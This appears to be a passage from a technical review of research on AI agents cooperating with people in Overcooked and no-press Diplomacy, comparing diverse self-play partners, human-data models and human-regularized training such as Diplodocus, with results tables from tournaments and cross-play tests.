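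This comparison favors varied partners over a simple model of human play. But it doesn't show that human data is less useful in general, because one agent trained with 96 different partners and the other with just one such model, built from only a few games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues mention evidence that training with several human models makes an agent more robust than training with one, and they suggest combining human-like partners with varied ones.

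Using varied partners also replaced a small amount of human data with a large amount of computation. The human recordings totaled 60,000 steps of play, and only half of them went into the training partner. The 32 self-play partners trained for a billion steps each. That much computation is practical in Overcooked but might not be in a bigger game.

### Human habits that the partners never show

If all of an agent's training partners try to maximize the game's score, the agent won't encounter some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method, with partners that had no reason to prefer tomatoes, ignores the person's choice and adds onions, so the team produces worthless mixed soup.

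The proposed remedy is to train with partners who have such preferences, even if those partners score lower under the rules. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce a poor partner when the game's reward doesn't match what people want. Someone has to know or guess which preferences to include, and human games are one source of that information.

Training with varied partners can nevertheless produce a very good partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, which had trained with deliberately different conventions, scored higher with them than an expert human partner did, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). In 2,349 of 5,000 situations examined from these games, one convention was more likely than all the others together. In the rest, no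 convention clearly fitted, so preparing for a wide range of situations may have mattered as much as finding the conventions that people use.

Recent Overcooked studies still rely on generated partners. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) each train an agent with 16 self-play partners that differ in style and skill, then test it with a separate set of partners produced in the same way.

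This checks whether the agent can cooperate with new individuals, but not with new kinds of partner. If the procedure never produces a cook who insists on tomatoes, that cook will be missing from both training and testing, so the test can't reveal the blind spot the partners share.

Other studies therefore use people to test whether the generated partners vary in the right ways. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) examines how well its population of eight agents covers the conventions human partners use. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people play in two complex kitchens, one with a choice of dishes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) pairs its agents with 73 people and with a model that imitates human play.

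### Diplomacy from scratch

The same issue arises in Diplomacy, a game that is much harder to cover with generated partners. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in advance and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support order must match the attack exactly. Players usually negotiate between turns, but the programs described here play no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages.

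In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so training could easily miss a crucial one. In one position, France looks strong unless Austria chooses one of two combinations of orders, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

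DORA searched for overlooked moves by changing the orders of a few neighboring units in combinations that already seemed good. It kept any new combination that did better against the current strategy. In the two-player version of the game, this raised DORA's rating from 927 to 1,023, whereas sampling random combinations raised it only to 956. This is evidence that a program can find some overlooked moves without human help, although only those close to moves it already rates highly.

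In that two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 percent against top players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. The players could practice against it as often as they liked beforehand, so the games were a reasonable test of whether people could find a simple weakness.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained an adversary against the fixed program, and the adversary won 90.5 percent of its games. Continuing the search for overlooked moves during play reduced this to 85.8 percent. DORA, like KataGo, was therefore both superhuman and highly exploitable. The researchers point out that the adversary's task is easier in a game with simultaneous moves, since it doesn't have to keep its own play unpredictable.

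The adversary started as a copy of DORA. A similar attempt in Go, with an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo, made no progress. An adversary can therefore sometimes find a program's weaknesses even when it starts with the same judgement, though differences between the games may explain much of why the results differed.

### Incompatible conventions in the seven-player game

Diplomacy, a seven-player game, depends on cooperation as well as competition. Two players attacking a third have to choose which unit will attack and which will support it. Either choice can work, but a player who learned one will fail among players who all learned the other.

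Earlier programs had learned such conventions from people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, for example, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program on more than 150,000 human games. To test whether DORA's conventions were compatible with these, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each has an average score of 14.3 percent. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, combines search with networks trained on human games.

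| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored slightly below average among copies of SearchBot, while SearchBot scored almost nothing among copies of DORA. Incompatible conventions can explain both results, but weak play can't. Among copies of Paquette's weaker program, DORA scored above average, at 22.8 percent.

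Even two training runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting parameters did badly with each other. This suggests that separate runs can produce partners that follow different conventions. It also suggests that there are many possible conventions, and that any one run is unlikely to settle on those that people use.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

The self-play program in the last two rows of the table started from human games and did not update the network that proposed moves for its training games. Bakhtin and many of the same colleagues later used a more flexible restriction. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, introduced Diplodocus, in which each player *i* maximizes

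$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

The term *u* is the expected score when player *i* follows the strategy π_*i* and the others follow π_−*i*. The strategy τ imitates human play and stays fixed throughout training. As in AlphaStar's penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*_KL measures the distance from human play, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. In AlphaStar, though, the penalty mainly helped the program explore and learn efficiently.

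When the calculation has run for long enough, the probability of an action *a* becomes proportional to

$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where *Q* is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose action A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, but B has an expected score of 0.25 and A only 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B about 15 percent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94 percent of the time. A small λ therefore lets a clear advantage override human habit, while human habit still settles the choice between moves of nearly equal value.

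Diplodocus varies λ in its calculations, treating each player sometimes as a close imitator of people (high λ) and sometimes as a stronger player who departs from human habits more readily (low λ). It then plays with a low λ itself. It can therefore prepare for human conventions without copying most human mistakes.

The researchers first tested Diplodocus among a mixed group of programs. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Four programs played 50 games each, with one program and six people in every game. Two of the programs were versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ.

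| Program | Use of human play | Average score among programs | Average score among people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from it | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for departing from it | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, with unchanged move proposals in training | 20% | – | – |
| BRBot | Imitations of people as the other players in training | 18% | 23% | 6 |
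| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The rank comes from ratings of the 43 people and programs that played at least five tournament games. The standard error is about one percentage point for scores among programs and three or four for scores among people.

Starting from human play raised the score in games among programs by only two points over DORA, while the penalty raised it by about fifteen. As in StarCraft II, keeping human play in training mattered much more than starting from it. DORA and DNVI got worse at predicting human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High still predicted them well as its score improved.

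BRBot is the closest equivalent to Carroll's Overcooked agent, because it learned the best response to a fixed imitation of people. It did better than DORA but worse than Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot learned to exploit blunders that its imitation makes more often than real people do. Diplodocus reduced this problem by letting the simulated people plan ahead. The quality of the human model may therefore matter as much as whether a program uses one.

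The tournament is good evidence that human-regularized play produces an expert-level program, but the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people or is clearly better than BRBot. Three experts who judged the programs' games without knowing which was which each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

The tournament is weaker evidence about blind spots because, as in AlphaStar's anonymous games, the players didn't know which of the others was the program. It also had no opponent trained specifically to beat Diplodocus, comparable to the adversary that had exploited DORA in the two-player game.

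These results also don't directly compare training on human data with training on a population of partners as varied as the one in Overcooked. Bakhtin and colleagues note that methods such as Strouse's have worked in simplified settings, but that nobody has shown they are competitive with people in large cooperative games.

The number of possible conventions is one reason for doubt. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 32 independently trained partners will almost certainly include both directions. But if self-play found a particular human convention only once in 1,000 runs, 32 partners would have about a 3 percent chance of including it. If people used that convention regularly, a modest collection of human games would contain it many times.
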